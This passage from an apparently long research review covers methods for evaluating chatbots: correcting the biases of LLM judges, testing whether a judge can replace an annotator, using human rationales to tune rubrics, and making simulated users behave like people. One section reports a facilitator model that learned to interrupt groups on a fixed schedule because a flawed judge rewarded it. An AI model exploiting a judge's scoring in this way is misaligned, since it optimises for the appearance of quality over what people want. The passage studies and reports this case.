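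*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested the trade-off on comparisons of chatbot responses. When the labelled examples had a different mix of outcomes from the test data, the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed within one percentage point of the truth on average, while the paper's own method, which resembles the difference estimator, was off by up to 14 points. When the mix was the same, the paper's method was much more precise. The Rogan–Gladen correction is most useful when the developer can't draw a random sample but has enough labels of both kinds.

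### Calibrating the scores and checking the result

Landesberg and Narayan's method uses the judge's numerical scores rather than only pass or fail verdicts. It fits a curve on a small labelled sample to predict a rating from each score, with the constraint that the predicted rating never falls as the score rises. The method can also adjust for length, so that a long response needs a higher score to get the same predicted rating. It then averages the predicted ratings over all responses and adds the average remaining error from the labelled sample. This is the difference estimator with a calibrated score in place of the judge's verdict.

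The method was tested on about 5,000 opening questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Five systems answered every question, and a cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, scored the answers. The reference ratings came from GPT-5 rather than people, so the experiment tests the statistics but not whether the method matches human judgement.

For the four systems meant to answer well, the confidence intervals based on the judge's raw scores never contained the true average. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, as they should. Correction mattered less for ranking. The raw scores already put 90.9% of pairs of systems in the right order, and the best version of the method raised this to 94.4%.

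The intervals also have to include the uncertainty of the correction itself, because an interval that treats the fitted curve as exact will be far too narrow. In one test with 1,000 questions, where only 5% of the responses had reference ratings, this uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the variance.

### Can a judge replace an annotator?

Calderon and colleagues' Alternative Annotator Test helps decide whether to use an LLM judge instead of recruiting another annotator. It compares the judge directly with each annotator, and it needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 rated items. A high correlation with human ratings isn't enough to make this decision, because there is no agreed value at which a judge is good enough.

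Suppose three annotators label a conversation good, good and bad, and the judge labels it good. The test first leaves out the annotator who chose "bad" and compares that annotator's label and the judge's label with the remaining two. The judge's label matches both and the annotator's matches neither, so the judge wins. When the test leaves out one of the other annotators, that annotator's label and the judge's each match one of the remaining two. This tie counts as a success for both.

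Repeating this for every item gives two rates for each annotator: how often the judge does at least as well as the annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats an annotator if

judge's rate > annotator's rate − ε

by a statistically significant margin, after a correction for testing several annotators. The judge passes the test if it beats at least half of them.

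The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the judge is. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. A judge can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces. If an expert's rate is 80% and the judge's is 70%, the judge can still win that comparison if the test includes enough items.

Across ten datasets, the results depended heavily on the task. None of the six models passed on MT-Bench, where three experts compared pairs of conversations. GPT-4o did at least as well as a randomly chosen expert 77% of the time, but that figure includes ties, and the experts' own rates were high too. All six models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current judges.

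The original test works best when the same annotators rate all the items, which is rare with crowdworkers. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws groups of human ratings, replaces one rating in each group with the judge's, and checks whether agreement within the groups falls. About 100 items were often enough, and judges passed in about half of the cases.

A judge can pass either test without being accurate. Calderon and colleagues warn that a judge may pass because the annotators are weak, so they recommend reporting how well the annotators agree. More importantly for dialogue, both tests need several people to rate the same conversation. Each conversation has only one user, so the tests can show that a judge could replace one of several readers, but not that it could replace the user.

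### When does a correction expire?

A correction depends on the assistant, judge and users it was estimated from. If any of them changes, the developer has to check the correction again, but not every change requires new human ratings.

A new assistant usually changes the judge's error rates. Even if users' requests stay the same, its conversations may contain mistakes that the judge overlooks more often. Suppose people would pass 70% of each assistant's conversations, old and new. The judge wrongly passes 50% of the old assistant's bad conversations but 60% of the new one's, perhaps because the new one apologises more gracefully. The judge's pass rates are then 82% and 85%. If the developer uses the old error rates in the Rogan–Gladen formula, the new assistant's corrected pass rate is nearly 77%, which widens its false lead from 3 points to almost 7.

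*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that the weaker the judge, the more a shared correction can exaggerate such differences. Subtracting the same 12 points from both assistants' scores would leave the false lead at 3 points.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking the correction by collecting about 50 to 200 new human ratings for each assistant and testing whether their average difference from the corrected scores is zero. In their experiment, a correction fitted to one system also worked for three others, including a larger model and one with a different prompt. It failed for a system designed to give unhelpful answers, overestimating its quality by 31 points on a 100-point scale, although the corrected scores still correctly ranked that system last.

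A small check detects only large errors. In the pass-rate example, 100 new ratings would give the average difference a standard error of about 4 points. The check would usually miss an error of 5 points, so passing it doesn't guarantee that the old correction still works. The developer can get more from the same ratings by using them to make a new difference estimate for that assistant.

**A new judge version** can take less work to handle, because people's ratings of the old conversations remain valid. The developer can run the new judge on those conversations and calculate a new correction. Skipping this step is risky, because a new judge may shift some assistants' scores more than others, as happened in Gong and colleagues' small rescoring test. Changing the judge's prompt calls for the same check.

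**New users** may have different standards or different problems. LLM-Rubric can't learn a new user's rating habits without ratings from that person, although it can average its predictions over the raters it was trained on. Corrections for a whole system can also depend on the mix of users. A judge might score conversations 10 points too high for one group and 10 points too low for another. If the groups are equally large, the errors cancel and no correction seems necessary. If the first group grows to 80% of users, the judge's average will be 6 points too high. Ratings from each important group would reveal this, but collecting them costs more because every group needs a large enough sample.

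A correction may not hold for kinds of data that the human labels leave out. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, used 164 labelled pairs of review comments to correct a judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The full set included pairs in which people wrote both comments, but the labelled sample had none. The study calls it "plausible but untested" that the judge's error rates were the same for those pairs. Labelling a few dozen of them would have provided at least a rough test.

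## What do written reasons add to ratings?

Suppose an assistant files Mei Davis's return without asking her to confirm it, then ends the conversation curtly. A human rater fails the conversation because she never agreed to the return. An LLM judge also fails it, but only because of the tone. The two ratings match, so they count as agreement in kappa and every other agreement measure, and a numerical correction has nothing to correct. If the developer acts on the judge's verdict and the next version says a friendly goodbye but still doesn't ask for confirmation, the judge will pass it and the human rater will fail it again.

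Written reasons would reveal this mismatch early. A developer can put them in the judge's prompt as examples, use them to rewrite the judge's criteria, or train a model on them. All three methods have had some success, mostly outside ordinary conversations between one user and an assistant. It is harder to tell how much the reasons themselves contribute, because they usually come with ratings, extra examples and extra text.

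### Rationales as examples

Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, wanted to know whether a chatbot told to be sarcastic or cold stays that way over 100 turns. They had 90,000 replies to score, so they used an LLM judge. Five people first rated 36 replies, spread evenly over three styles (sarcastic, cold and default), four subject areas and three stages of the conversation. The raters used seven-point scales and wrote a short reason for each rating.

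For each new reply, a program picks three of the 36 rated replies by matching style, subject and stage, and adds them to the judge's prompt. Each example includes all five people's ratings and reasons, so the judge also sees where people disagreed. The judge then scores the new reply, and the only other part of that conversation it sees is the user's message just before the reply. The table shows how well the judge's scores matched people's average ratings on replies held back for testing.

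| | Agreement among people (Krippendorff's alpha) | Judge's correlation with people | Judge's mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.8 |
| Negative emotion | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.7 |
| Inappropriate communication | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.6 |
| Empathic language | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.4 |
| Human-likeness | 0.59 | 0.54 | 2.0 |

The judge did well on everything except human-likeness, where its average error was a third of the scale. People also disagreed more about human-likeness, but this explains little of the judge's poor performance. If we treat 0.59 as one rater's reliability, a perfect judge could still reach a correlation of about 0.94 with the average of five raters.

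The other correlations are impressive, but the paper doesn't report how many replies the test included. It also doesn't compare the judge with one that saw the same examples without the reasons, so the ratings alone may have been enough to produce these correlations.

The judge could also get a strong correlation across all three styles by copying ratings from the examples the program picks, even if it couldn't tell a mildly sarcastic reply from a cruel one. The researchers hid the chatbot's style instructions from the judge so that the instructions wouldn't influence its scores. But when the judge scores a sarcastic reply, the program shows it other sarcastic replies, which people had probably rated high for negative emotion.

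### Rationales as a guide to the rubric

A developer can use the reasons to improve the rubric, the written criteria that the judge follows, instead of adding examples to every prompt. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called Reasoning-Aligned Rubric Tuning. The researchers developed it at Netflix for short texts that tell viewers why the service recommends a title, for example because it resembles a film they have watched. A judge can give these texts a failing grade for the wrong reason, just as it can with dialogues.

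People labelled about 900 of these texts as pass or fail and wrote a reason for every fail. Each of three criteria has its own judge, and the tuning works as follows:

1. The judge labels the texts using the current rubric and gives a reason for each label.
2. A second model, the meta-judge, looks at the texts that both the judge and the human failed. It compares the two reasons and decides whether they match.
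3. A third model rewrites the rubric to fix the judge's errors, which include both wrong labels and fails for the wrong reason.
4. The process repeats with the new rubric. At the end, the researchers keep the version with the best score on a separate set of texts.

That score is

3 × specificity + recall + reason agreement.

Specificity is the share of bad texts that the judge fails, and recall is the share of good texts that it passes. Reason agreement is the share of bad texts that the judge fails for the same reason as the human. If people fail 100 texts, and the judge fails 90 of them but gives the matching reason for only 70, its specificity is 0.9 and its reason agreement is 0.7. Specificity has triple weight because viewers see the bad texts that the judge passes, while the system only rewrites or drops the good texts that the judge fails.

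The reasons matter because the system sends them back to the model that wrote the text, which then has up to three more attempts. If a reason is wrong, the model makes the wrong repair, as happened with Mei Davis's assistant.

To test whether the reasons help, Kong and colleagues compared this method with an otherwise identical one in which the rewriting model saw only wrong labels. They repeated the comparison with eight random splits of the data. On one criterion, using the reasons improved specificity more than labels alone did but lowered recall. On another, the original rubric was already close to perfect and the two methods performed about the same. On the third, every rubric written from labels alone was worse than the original, while using the reasons improved specificity and reason agreement and slightly raised recall.

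This is one of the few experiments that come close to isolating the effect of written reasons, but the two methods also differed in the examples they used. With the reasons, the rewriting model also received texts that the judge had correctly failed but for the wrong reason. These extra examples could by themselves have taught it to recognise bad texts. A fairer comparison would give it the same extra texts without the reasons.

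The method also depends on the meta-judge. It agreed with trained raters 98.6% of the time on 300 pairs of reasons, but the paper doesn't report how many of these pairs matched. If nearly all did, a model that always answered "match" would do almost as well. Kong and colleagues say that comparing two reasons is easier than judging a text. They built the judge and the meta-judge on the same family of models, so the two may make similar mistakes.

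The retries provide weaker evidence that the reasons are useful. In a test on 1,000 texts, more passed with each extra attempt, and Kong and colleagues credit the judge's reasons for this. But some texts would pass on a second attempt by luck, and the judge that gives the reasons also decides which texts pass. The test would need a comparison in which texts were retried without the reasons.

Written comments can also reveal that the rubric is missing a criterion, which pass or fail ratings on the existing criteria can't do. During a five-week live test, people reviewed about 300 texts a week, and the judge stayed within the normal range of human raters on every measure. But the reviewers kept finding faults that these measures missed. Some texts compared two stand-up specials that had similar tags but came from very different cultural contexts, and others met every criterion but were confusing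 to read.

### A judge that taught a facilitator to interrupt

A poor rubric can do more damage when another model learns from the judge's verdicts. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained an LLM to help groups of three people discuss a policy, negotiate over money or choose a charity. At each point in the chat, this facilitator follows written rules to decide whether to speak and what to say. Other models revise these rules over many rounds, based partly on whether a judge prefers the actions that result from the new rules to those that result from the old ones.

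The judge's first rubric produced a kappa of only 0.29 with human annotators. When the researchers used it to train the facilitator, the facilitator acquired a rule to speak after a fixed number of participant messages. It acquired this rule because the judge gave higher scores to regular interruptions, though no annotator had endorsed it.

To improve the rubric, Liu and colleagues showed 20 annotators moments from real group conversations, each with two possible actions by the facilitator. The annotators chose the better action and wrote notes. Each of the 50 moments received four votes, and a two-two split counted as a tie. The researchers studied where the judge and the annotators agreed and disagreed. They concluded that people first considered how the conversation was going, and decided whether the facilitator should speak based on that rather than on how long it had been silent.

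The new rubric makes the judge do the same. Before looking at either action, the judge must classify the conversation as productive, just opening or shallow, confused, stalled, unproductive or settled, and quote evidence for its choice. It then scores the timing of each action against what that state requires. The rubric also limits the score for what the facilitator says. For example, a message that misdescribes the discussion can't score above 2 out of 5, however well written it is.

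With this rubric, kappa rose to 0.70. The judge agreed with the panel on 40 of the 50 moments, including every one where at least three annotators had chosen the same action. The panel was evenly split on the other ten.

This large improvement is probably somewhat overstated. The paper reports no separate test set, so the rubric may fit these 50 moments better than new ones. The researchers also had the votes and notes together, and didn't test whether they could have found the same pattern from the votes alone.

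They did run one comparison involving written reasons. While revising the rules, the system learned either from the judge's feedback alone or also from human conversations, including participants' survey answers and comments. Adding the human material raised the facilitator's win rate against expert-written prompts by only 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.68). However, the judge decided who won, which gave an advantage to the version trained only on its feedback. The human material did affect the rules. Of the 53 final rules, 25 came only from human conversations and comments, 14 only from the judge's feedback, and 14 from both.

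The judge preferred the final facilitator to the expert prompts in 61.4% of comparisons, counting ties as half. In live groups, participants reported less friction with the final facilitator (1.42 on a five-point scale) than with the expert prompts (1.60), but they didn't rate the facilitator itself any higher. The live results come from two studies with different participants, so some of these differences may reflect who took part.

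### Rationales as training data

Most datasets contain ratings without reasons, because writing a reason takes much longer than clicking a number. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, try to fill in the missing reasons with a reasoning model. For each rated item, the model writes sixteen analyses, each ending in a rating. The researchers keep only the first analysis whose rating matches the human one. They then train a smaller model to write this kind of analysis before giving its rating.

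The next table shows agreement with human ratings as Kendall's τ, which compares how often two sets of ratings put a pair of items in the same order with how often they put them in the opposite order.

| | Before training | Trained on ratings only | Trained on ratings and inferred reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies, helpfulness | 0.176 | 0.072 | 0.264 |
| Chatbot replies, correctness | 0.162 | 0.103 | 0.297 |
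| Short stories, complexity | 0.177 | 0.329 | 0.463 |
| Short stories, engagement | 0.275 | 0.166 | 0.048 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 0.197 | 0.191 | 0.281 |

On average, training on ratings alone didn't help, while adding inferred reasons raised τ by nearly half. The exception is engagement with short stories, where agreement fell almost to zero. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this task had too few good examples.

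The gain may come mostly from letting the model think before it rates, rather than from what the reasons say. The original model normally thinks in writing before it answers. Training on ratings alone removed this step, while training with reasons kept it. Another possible cause is that the model trained only on ratings seems to have learned all the tasks together, while the others learned one task each.

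Researchers could test whether the content of written reasons helps a model by giving each item a reason written for a different item with the same rating. This would keep the amount and style of text about the same. If the model improved just as much, the content of the reasons would not explain the gain. The same test would work for examples in a prompt.

Zhang and colleagues also used the inferred reasons to write more detailed instructions for four larger models, including GPT-5. Average τ rose from 0.316 to 0.361, but only from 0.366 to 0.390 on chatbot helpfulness. Even with the original instructions, the larger models agreed with people better than the small trained model did. Some of the gain may come from clearer wording that a model could have written without any reasons, since the new instructions were compared with the original ones.

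**Do inferred reasons count as human evidence?** People gave the ratings, but a model wrote the reasons, and the human rating only determined which analysis the researchers kept. This filter is weak because a model choosing ratings at random on a five-point scale would have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁶) of matching the human rating at least once in sixteen attempts. Even a relevant analysis can reach the right rating for the wrong reason, as happened when the judge failed Mei Davis's assistant for its tone. Zhang and colleagues don't test whether the inferred reasons match what people thought. They suggest asking raters to choose the analysis closest to their own reasoning, which would be quicker than writing one and provide some human evidence.

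### Learning how each person explains

When people do write their own reasons, a model can learn how each of them tends to explain a rating. Chen and colleagues tried this on the annotators described earlier, who judged whether one sentence follows from another. They first trained a separate version of a small model on each annotator's labels and explanations. They then trained each version further on pairs of responses to the same item, in which its own annotator's response was marked as preferred over that of another annotator who had chosen the same label. Because the labels matched, the model had to learn from differences in the explanations.

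This second stage minimises

L = −log σ(β[r(z⁺) − r(z⁻)]).

Here z⁺ is the target annotator's label and explanation, and z⁻ is the other annotator's. The function r measures how much more likely a response has become since the first stage, β controls the strength of the preference, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the target annotator's response becomes more likely relative to the other one.

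In one example, the first sentence calls a man "a bad lot" and the second calls him dishonest. The annotator objected that bad people can be honest or dishonest. After the first stage, the model's reason was that he could also be a good person, which misses the annotator's point. After the second stage, its reason matched the annotator's.

The second stage made the explanations easier to match to the right annotator but didn't make the predicted labels more accurate. When a Qwen3 model wrote the explanations, another LLM matched 30.0% of them correctly after the first stage and 32.8% after the second, compared with 25% for guessing. The Qwen3 model predicted the annotator's label correctly 63.8% of the time after the first stage and 62.7% after the second. The pattern was similar on a task that involved rating how closely two sentences matched in meaning.

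A model can get better at sounding like a rater without getting better at predicting the rater's judgments. Surface features such as length and word choice were enough to identify who wrote a single annotation 50.2% of the time, so some of what the model learns is writing style. The main results don't include a model trained only on labels, so they don't show whether explanations help predict ratings.

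Using this method for dialogue would require the same person to rate and explain many conversations. Chen and colleagues had hundreds of annotations from each of their four annotators, but most chatbot users would probably explain only a few ratings.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

People don't always know why they gave a rating. Someone who felt vaguely annoyed may give a 2, then look for a fault to justify it, and the easiest fault to name may not be the one that annoyed them. None of these studies tests how often human raters do this.

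Zhang and colleagues tested reasons that a model wrote after a person had given a rating. They gave the model the rating and asked how someone might have arrived at it. Another model then had to recover the rating from the explanation, with any mention of the rating removed. The researchers used the explanations that passed this test to write new instructions for judges.

For engagement with short stories, instructions based on explanations written after the rating raised τ from 0.303 to 0.330, while instructions based on reasoning written before the rating raised it to 0.380. For the correctness of chatbot replies, the two kinds of instructions ranked replies about equally well, raising τ from 0.354 to 0.376 and 0.370. But the instructions based on explanations written afterwards raised the mean squared error from 1.92 to 2.28, while the others lowered it to 1.72. Invented reasons can therefore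 help a judge rank replies without making its scores more accurate.

Recovering the rating from an explanation is also a limited check. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome Classification*, show why in a study of legal cases. They trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, then used two automatic methods to pick out the passages that mattered most to its prediction. One of their measures, before a final adjustment, is

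sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(passages only)),

where p is the classifier's confidence in its prediction. If the classifier is 90% confident with the full text and 85% confident with only the selected passages, sufficiency is 0.95. By this and similar measures, the passages explained the predictions well.

One legal expert marked the important passages in ten cases, and another assessed whether these passages and the automatically selected ones supported the outcome. The classifier's reasons differed substantially from the experts'. The sample is small, selecting passages is different from writing a reason, and the study concerns a model's reasons rather than those of human raters. Still, it shows that a passage can reliably lead a model to its answer without being a reason an expert would accept.

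Whether a rater's stated reasons need to be the real ones depends on how the developer uses them. If they only help an LLM judge reproduce human ratings, even invented reasons may be good enough, and the developer can measure the improvement on new ratings. A developer who wants to know what to fix needs the real reasons, and can check a reason by correcting only the fault the rater named and asking for a new rating. If the assistant now asks Mei Davis to confirm the return and the rater still fails the conversation, the missing confirmation was not the whole reason.

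## Can prompts and profiles make a simulated user behave like a person?

Correcting the judge doesn't correct errors caused by the simulated user. The easiest way to simulate a user is to prompt a general-purpose model to act as one. Zhou et al. and Seshadri et al. found that customers simulated this way were much more polite than people and gave misleading success rates. A developer can try to fix this by telling the model more about the person it is playing, which requires no training.

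### Why an assistant plays a poor user

Developers train chatbots to answer clearly, politely and completely, and a model prompted to play a user keeps many of these habits. Real users often don't know exactly what to ask for, and they stop when they have what they want or run out of patience. The judge prompt in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) lists some typical faults of simulated users, such as asking "How can I help?", writing polished messages when playing a terse user, and merging several follow-up questions into one.

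Chat models receive a conversation with each message labelled "user" or "assistant", and they are trained to write the assistant's messages. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) found that GPT models simulating users stayed in character better when these labels were swapped, so that the simulated user's messages were labelled "assistant". The simulated users still differed clearly from people.

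Their framework, Realsim, starts from 1,000 real chatbot conversations in 16 areas, such as travel planning and mental health. A model summarises each user's task, and a simulator attempts the same task with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The researchers compared real and simulated users on eight dimensions, including length, feedback, emotion and personal information. Some simulators received only the persona "a human user", while others received a persona written for the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes.

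| | User's words per conversation | Difference from people in feedback | Difference from people in personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150 | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini, general persona | 418 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, specific persona | 524 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, general persona | 659 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, specific persona | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 |

The last two columns give the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of percentages. It is 0 when people and simulators have the same mix of categories and 100 when the mixes don't overlap. Specific personas made the simulators less realistic on this measure of personal information, perhaps because the models tended to mention everything in their prompts.

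Simulated users also gave much more positive feedback and caused less friction. Liu and colleagues suggest that tests with such users may make chatbots look too good. This is plausible, but they compared the users' behaviour, not the chatbot's performance.

Simulators sometimes write shorter messages than people do. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), which uses a different selection of real chatbot conversations, people averaged 113 words per message, while prompted simulators averaged between 68 and 92. Many of the people were probably pasting in long texts. Most of the simulators also continued conversations for too long, averaging 6.5 to 8.6 turns compared with 4.3 for people. A prompt that limited length reduced the average to 4.45 turns, but the longest message in each conversation still averaged only 160 words, compared with 252 for people. Telling simulators to "be brief" could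 therefore make them less realistic in some settings, even if it helps in others.

Telling a model to be difficult doesn't work reliably either. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues, 2026) examines ten behaviours, including misunderstandings, evasive answers, repetition and interruptions. Its test, CoCoEval, uses meetings and debates between people, not conversations with an assistant. For each of 300 conversations, a single model writes the next 30 turns for all the speakers, and an LLM judge compares the result with what the people actually said.

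The researchers tried a plain prompt and one that listed the ten behaviours and asked the simulated user to show each as often as it had occurred so far. The table shows the judge's scores for GPT-4.1 on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Consistency | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| Plain prompt, one turn at a time | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| Plain prompt, all 30 turns at once | 9.5 | 9.7 |
| List of behaviours, one turn at a time | 1.3 | 1.3 |
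| List of behaviours, all 30 turns at once | 9.3 | 9.4 |

With the same list, GPT-4.1 was either far more difficult than people or hardly difficult, depending on how many turns it wrote at once. GPT-5.1 scored 4.6 for consistency with the list, close to people's 5.2, but its speakers misunderstood one another unnaturally often. The LLM judge also makes mistakes. In a check against human annotators, it marked 42 turns as unclear in intent, while they marked about 10 on average.

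Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared 100,000 real conversations with simulated versions in *Real or Robotic?* and found that models were best at imitating people who wrote like the models themselves. To simulate other people, a developer has to give the model information about how those people behave.

### SimulatorArena's profiles

In SimulatorArena, Dou and colleagues tested whether a detailed profile of each user would make a simulated user behave more like that person. Their 107 participants used nine assistants in total, holding 450 conversations about maths problems and 459 about documents. In tutoring, participants chose a fairly hard problem and could write down their first steps before asking for help. In document creation, they chose an email or letter, a blog post or a piece of creative writing, and first answered at least six questions about what they wanted to write. Afterwards,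 they rated the interaction from 1 to 10 and either submitted an answer to the maths problem or rated the finished document.

The basic simulator was GPT-4o, which knew the user's task and reasoned privately before each message. The researchers then added a profile, which they made as follows:

1. For maths, GPT-4o lists the concepts needed to solve the problem. It reads the real conversation and decides whether the user knows each concept well, understands it partly, struggles with it or hasn't met it yet. For documents, it extracts preferences such as tone and how to sign off.
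2. To describe how people write and interact, the researchers start with 21 general attributes, such as grammar and how thoroughly someone answers. They show GPT-4o ten real conversations next to simulated versions and ask what distinguishes them. After ten rounds and some trimming, there are 29 attributes for tutoring and 28 for documents.
3. GPT-4o works out these attributes for each user from the user's conversation. The profile can also include a range for message length. If the real messages had between 3 and 43 words, the simulator's should have between 1 and 45.

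The simulator then held a new conversation about the same task, and GPT-4o rated the assistant. The correlations in the table are rank correlations between these ratings and the human ratings.

| | Tutoring | Document creation |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people, no profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with people, best profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Words per message, people | 15.5 | 32.6 |
| Words per message, no profile | 89.5 | 123.9 |
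| Words per message, best profile | 23.5 | 58.2 |
| Cost per conversation, people | $5.33 | $6.50 |
| Cost per conversation, best profile | $0.09 | $0.10 |

These correlations are across 27 groups of conversations, not individual conversations. Each group combines one assistant with one of three difficulty levels or document types. With so few groups, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.89, even if we treat the groups as independent. The improvement over using no profile was statistically significant for both tasks.

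The best profile for tutoring described only how the user interacted, such as how often they asked for clarification, while document creation needed the full profile. Describing only the user's writing style helped little in either task, which suggests that assistants cope well with unusual grammar and punctuation. The simulator followed the instructions about interaction less reliably as the profile grew, so more detail wasn't always better. It also often failed to copy people's grammar mistakes, sentence fragments and informal maths notation.

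The profiles came from the same conversations the simulator was meant to reproduce. Suppose a tutor explains something badly and the student keeps asking it to try again. GPT-4o may record this as the student's habit. The simulated student then asks the same tutor for repeated explanations, and the tutor gets a low rating, as it did from the real student. Some of this agreement would come from information about the tutor that leaked into the profile. Dou and colleagues used general attributes instead of copying messages, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

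A stricter test would be to build a profile from one conversation and use it to predict how the same person rates a different assistant. Participants averaged more than eight conversations each, so the data may already allow this.

Dou and colleagues also ranked 18 assistants, including newer ones such as GPT-5, using the same profiles for all. This prevents a profile from favouring the assistant it came from. GPT-5 ranked first, but their participants never used the newer assistants, so it is unclear whether people would agree with the new ranking.

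### Borrowing other people's habits

A developer testing a new assistant doesn't yet have conversations with it to build profiles from, but could borrow profiles of people who use other chatbots. Kantharuban and Mueller distinguish a matched profile, which describes the person being simulated, from a sampled one, which describes somebody else. A matched profile can help reproduce a known conversation, but a developer who wants to predict how new users will behave needs sampled profiles.

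In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) made 7,275 profiles from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Each profile contains up to 15 commands for the simulator, usually with examples from the user's own messages. One command is to repeat words for emphasis, with the example "the most the most famous food". The examples show how far to take each habit, since without them the simulator may caricature the person.

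The researchers tested matched profiles by simulating 600 WildChat conversations with and without them. An LLM judge compared each simulation with the original conversation and assessed whether the simulated user matched the real one on five dimensions.

| Share judged to match | Without profile | With profile |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and emotion | 7.2% | 39.0% |
| Writing style | 6.2% | 26.2% |
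| Subject knowledge | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| Sharing information | 7.7% | 36.0% |
| Pacing | 6.5% | 32.0% |
| Average | 24.2% | 45.3% |

Subject knowledge was already close to perfect, which raises both averages. On the other four dimensions, the profiles raised the match rate from 7% to 33%, but they still failed about two times in three. These failures may partly reflect normal variation, but the study doesn't report how often two real conversations by the same person would match.

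Zhu and colleagues removed examples that came from the conversation being tested, but they kept the commands, which GPT-4o had written after reading all of the user's conversations, including that one. In 150 of the 600 cases, the user had only one conversation, so every command came from the conversation being tested. GPT-4o also played both the user and the assistant and judged the match, which could make the results look better than they would to people.

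The same study found that models exaggerate instructions about mood. Some τ-bench briefs describe the customer as "extremely distraught". Llama 3 70B responded with stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o just wrote that it was really upset, so the same brief can produce very different customers depending on the model. Removing mood instructions cut the average length of GPT-5-mini's messages from 1,218 characters to 514.

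The researchers then ran τ-bench with randomly sampled WildChat profiles. GPT-4.1 was the assistant, and six models took turns as the customer. The table shows the assistant's success rate, averaged over the six customer models.

| Customer's brief | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with instructions about mood and behaviour | 48.7% | 61.4% |
| Task only | 48.3% | 68.4% |
| Task and a real user's profile | 45.1% | 64.9% |

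Zhu and colleagues argue that exaggerated moods made the original shop tasks artificially hard. The results for individual models don't fit this explanation well. Removing the behavioural instructions barely changed how GPT-4o wrote but raised success by 16.7 points. It changed GPT-5-mini's messages greatly but raised success by only 1.8 points. The language model that separated the tasks from these instructions may also have simplified some of the tasks.

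They describe the profiles as a realistic stress test, and some of the failures support this. When a terse customer told the assistant to cancel the reservations "as listed", it cancelled four instead of two. But in another case, the simulated customer was supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling. With a hesitant user's profile, it agreed to cancel the first time. Because the customer hadn't followed its brief, the failed run is weak evidence about the assistant. Jain and Sandhu's tests showed that such lapses matter a great deal.

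The effect of adding profiles to the shop tasks also depended on the model playing the customer, ranging from a 15.5-point drop in success rate to a 5.7-point rise. No people took part in these runs, so it isn't clear whether profiles brought the success rates closer to those with real customers.

WildChat's users may also be a poor substitute for a company's customers, since they tend to be young and educated. Only 38 profiles belonged to the group aged 55 and over, and these ages are uncertain. GPT-4o extracted ages that users had mentioned, but other ages were guessed from the conversation. In a test on users who had stated their age, the guessing method was right in 30 of the 54 cases where it gave an answer.

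### Searching for better personas

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) uses an automated search to find the instructions instead. The search starts with a program that writes several personas for each task, based on traits such as terseness and scepticism. The personas change how the customer communicates but are meant to leave the task unchanged. After a round of simulated conversations, a language model reviews the best and worst ones and edits the program. The search keeps the programs that score well and repeats the process.

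The score combines two measures:

score = λ · (average probability of being human) + (1 − λ) · coverage.

The probability comes from a classifier trained to distinguish people from the default simulator by 19 features, such as message length and how often the user pushes back. Coverage checks that the personas span the range of human behaviour, since a hundred copies of one convincing customer would fool the classifier too. Each conversation becomes a point in a space with 19 dimensions. Let a be the average distance from each human point to the nearest persona, b the average distance from each persona to the nearest human point, and d the average distance between two human points. Then

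coverage = max(0, 1 − (a + b) / 2d).

If a and b are each half of d, coverage is 0.5. Missing a type of person increases a, and inventing an unrealistic one increases b.

The next table compares people, the default simulator and the evolved personas on the shop tasks of τ²-bench (the successor to τ-bench) and on WildChat conversations. The behaviour score averages the four behaviour measures in Zhou and colleagues' User-Sim Index.

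| | People | Default simulator | Evolved personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, probability of being human | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| Shop, coverage | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Shop, behaviour score | 87.8 | 35.1 | 76.5 |
| WildChat, probability of being human | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| WildChat, coverage | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| WildChat, behaviour score | 81.4 | 37.3 | 49.7 |

Sixteen people also read shop conversations without knowing who had written them. They judged the customer to be human 80.4% of the time for evolved personas, 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the default simulator.

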